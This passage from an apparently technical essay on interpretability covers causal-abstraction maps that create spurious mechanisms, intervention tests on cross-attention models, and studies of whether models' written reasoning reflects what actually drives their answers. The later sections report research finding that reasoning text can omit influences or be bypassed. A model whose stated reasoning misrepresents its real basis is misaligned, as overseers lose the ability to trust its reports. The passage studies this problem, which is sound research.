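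Linear maps can also create a mechanism that the network doesn't use. In *Parasite Features*, Sutter, Yao and colleagues (2026) trained one to make a language model follow an absurd rule, in which "the man" takes a singular verb and "the woman" a plural one. The map linked a direction that separates the genders with an unrelated direction that controls the verb, so exchanging the combined variable pushed the verb toward the form the rule required. A similar map seemed to find the carried "1" that Llama-3.1-8B might use to add two-digit numbers. But deleting the two dimensions involved lowered accuracy only from 99.1% to 98.8%, while deleting random pairs left it at 99.1%. The small extra loss means the variable could play a minor role, and other components may have compensated for its deletion, but the model clearly didn't depend heavily on it.

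This is a broader version of the dormant-pathway problem in the dispute between Makelov's and Wu's groups. Here both directions can be active in ordinary runs, and only the link between them is artificial. All these experiments used networks without latent context, but searching a cross-attention model's hidden states for "which object is nearer" could create the same kind of false link.

Geiger, Harding and Icard (2025), in *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation*, defend the method by separating implementation from explanation. They accept that a network implements an algorithm in a minimal sense whenever some map, however contrived, makes the interventions match. A good explanation must also predict what the network does with new inputs. Suppose a child judges whether two pairs of pictures show the same relation. If we think the child follows a general rule, we should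 expect the child to manage with arrows in place of faces. A map that is only a lookup table for the old pictures gives no reason to expect this.

That seems the right standard, and it makes the choice of test inputs as important as the score. It doesn't fully answer the critics, because two different algorithms may also give the same outputs on the new inputs. As a partial remedy, Khanzadeh and colleagues list candidate algorithms, choose an intervention for which the remaining candidates predict different results, discard those that are wrong, and repeat. In the street scene, moving the van in front of the cyclist distinguishes the model that makes the comparison from the one that reads only the cyclist's distance. But the method's guarantee holds only if the list included a correct description. When the researchers tested networks that bypassed a unit that every candidate relied on, 20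 extra random interventions refuted 69% of the conclusions about that unit.

Much of this problem is avoidable with latent context. Researchers can edit a scene and encode it again without an alignment map, so the proof about unlimited maps doesn't apply to the result. If the answers reverse exactly when the order of the distances reverses, including at new distances and with new objects, the whole system follows the comparison rule in that range. The dispute is about the further claim that particular hidden states hold the distances and that the language model compares them there.

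### Written reasoning and latent context

Many models write out their reasoning before they answer, but this text may not show how they used the context. Next-token training rewards text that resembles the training examples, and such text needn't mention whatever feature of the vectors changed the answer. The context also affects the answer through hidden states, whether or not the text mentions it.

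A model's written reasoning can omit something that influenced its answer. *When to Call an Apple Red* (2026) cites earlier work in which models' reasoning rarely mentioned biases that came from images but mentioned explicit cues in the text more often. *Journey Before Destination* (2025) describes chains of reasoning that report the image accurately but still end in a wrong answer, and finds that a chain's accuracy about the image is only weakly related to whether its final answer is right.

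Whether the written words affect the answer is a separate matter, which needs its own intervention. Sathyanarayanan, Nagarsekar and Rathore (2026), in *Bypassing the Rationale*, patched the hidden states of the reasoning text in several text-only models, using states from a run without reasoning. They measured the fall $\Delta_r$ in the log-probability of the reference answer and the fall $\Delta_c$ after patching the same number of other positions. Their score for each layer is

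$$\frac{\Delta_r - \Delta_c}{\Delta_r + \Delta_c},$$

with negative values and very small effects set to zero. Falls of 0.6 and 0.2, for example, give a score of 0.5. The average over layers was 0.082 for Phi-4-mini-reasoning, 0.007 for the much larger Phi-4 and zero for Qwen3-4B. A low score doesn't prove that the model ignored its reasoning, because earlier layers may already have moved the information to positions that the patch leaves alone.

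*On the Faithfulness of Visual Thinking* (2025) examines reasoning that alternates between written and visual steps. It reports that altering the written steps changed predictions considerably, while altering the visual steps left them almost unchanged. Both kinds of step are part of the model's output, so the result doesn't measure how a cross-attention model uses vectors supplied from outside.

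A successful context test doesn't show that the model's written reasoning is faithful. Suppose the driving assistant writes "The cyclist is 3 m away and the van is 5 m away, so the cyclist is nearer." If the experimenter moves the van to 8 m and the sentence changes to match, the context affects the writing, but the answer may still come from the cyclist's distance alone. If the experimenter then moves the van to 2 m and the model correctly writes "2 m" but still answers "cyclist", the stated comparison did not produce the answer.

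A cross-attention model can consult the context again at every word it writes, so the context can influence the answer directly or through the written reasoning. The experimenter can separate these routes by combining the reasoning written for one scene with the context vectors of another. The direct route is stronger in that conflict if the answer matches the scene the vectors came from, and the written route is stronger if it matches the scene the reasoning describes. The model has to process the reasoning again with the new vectors, because its stored hidden states would otherwise contain information from the first scene.
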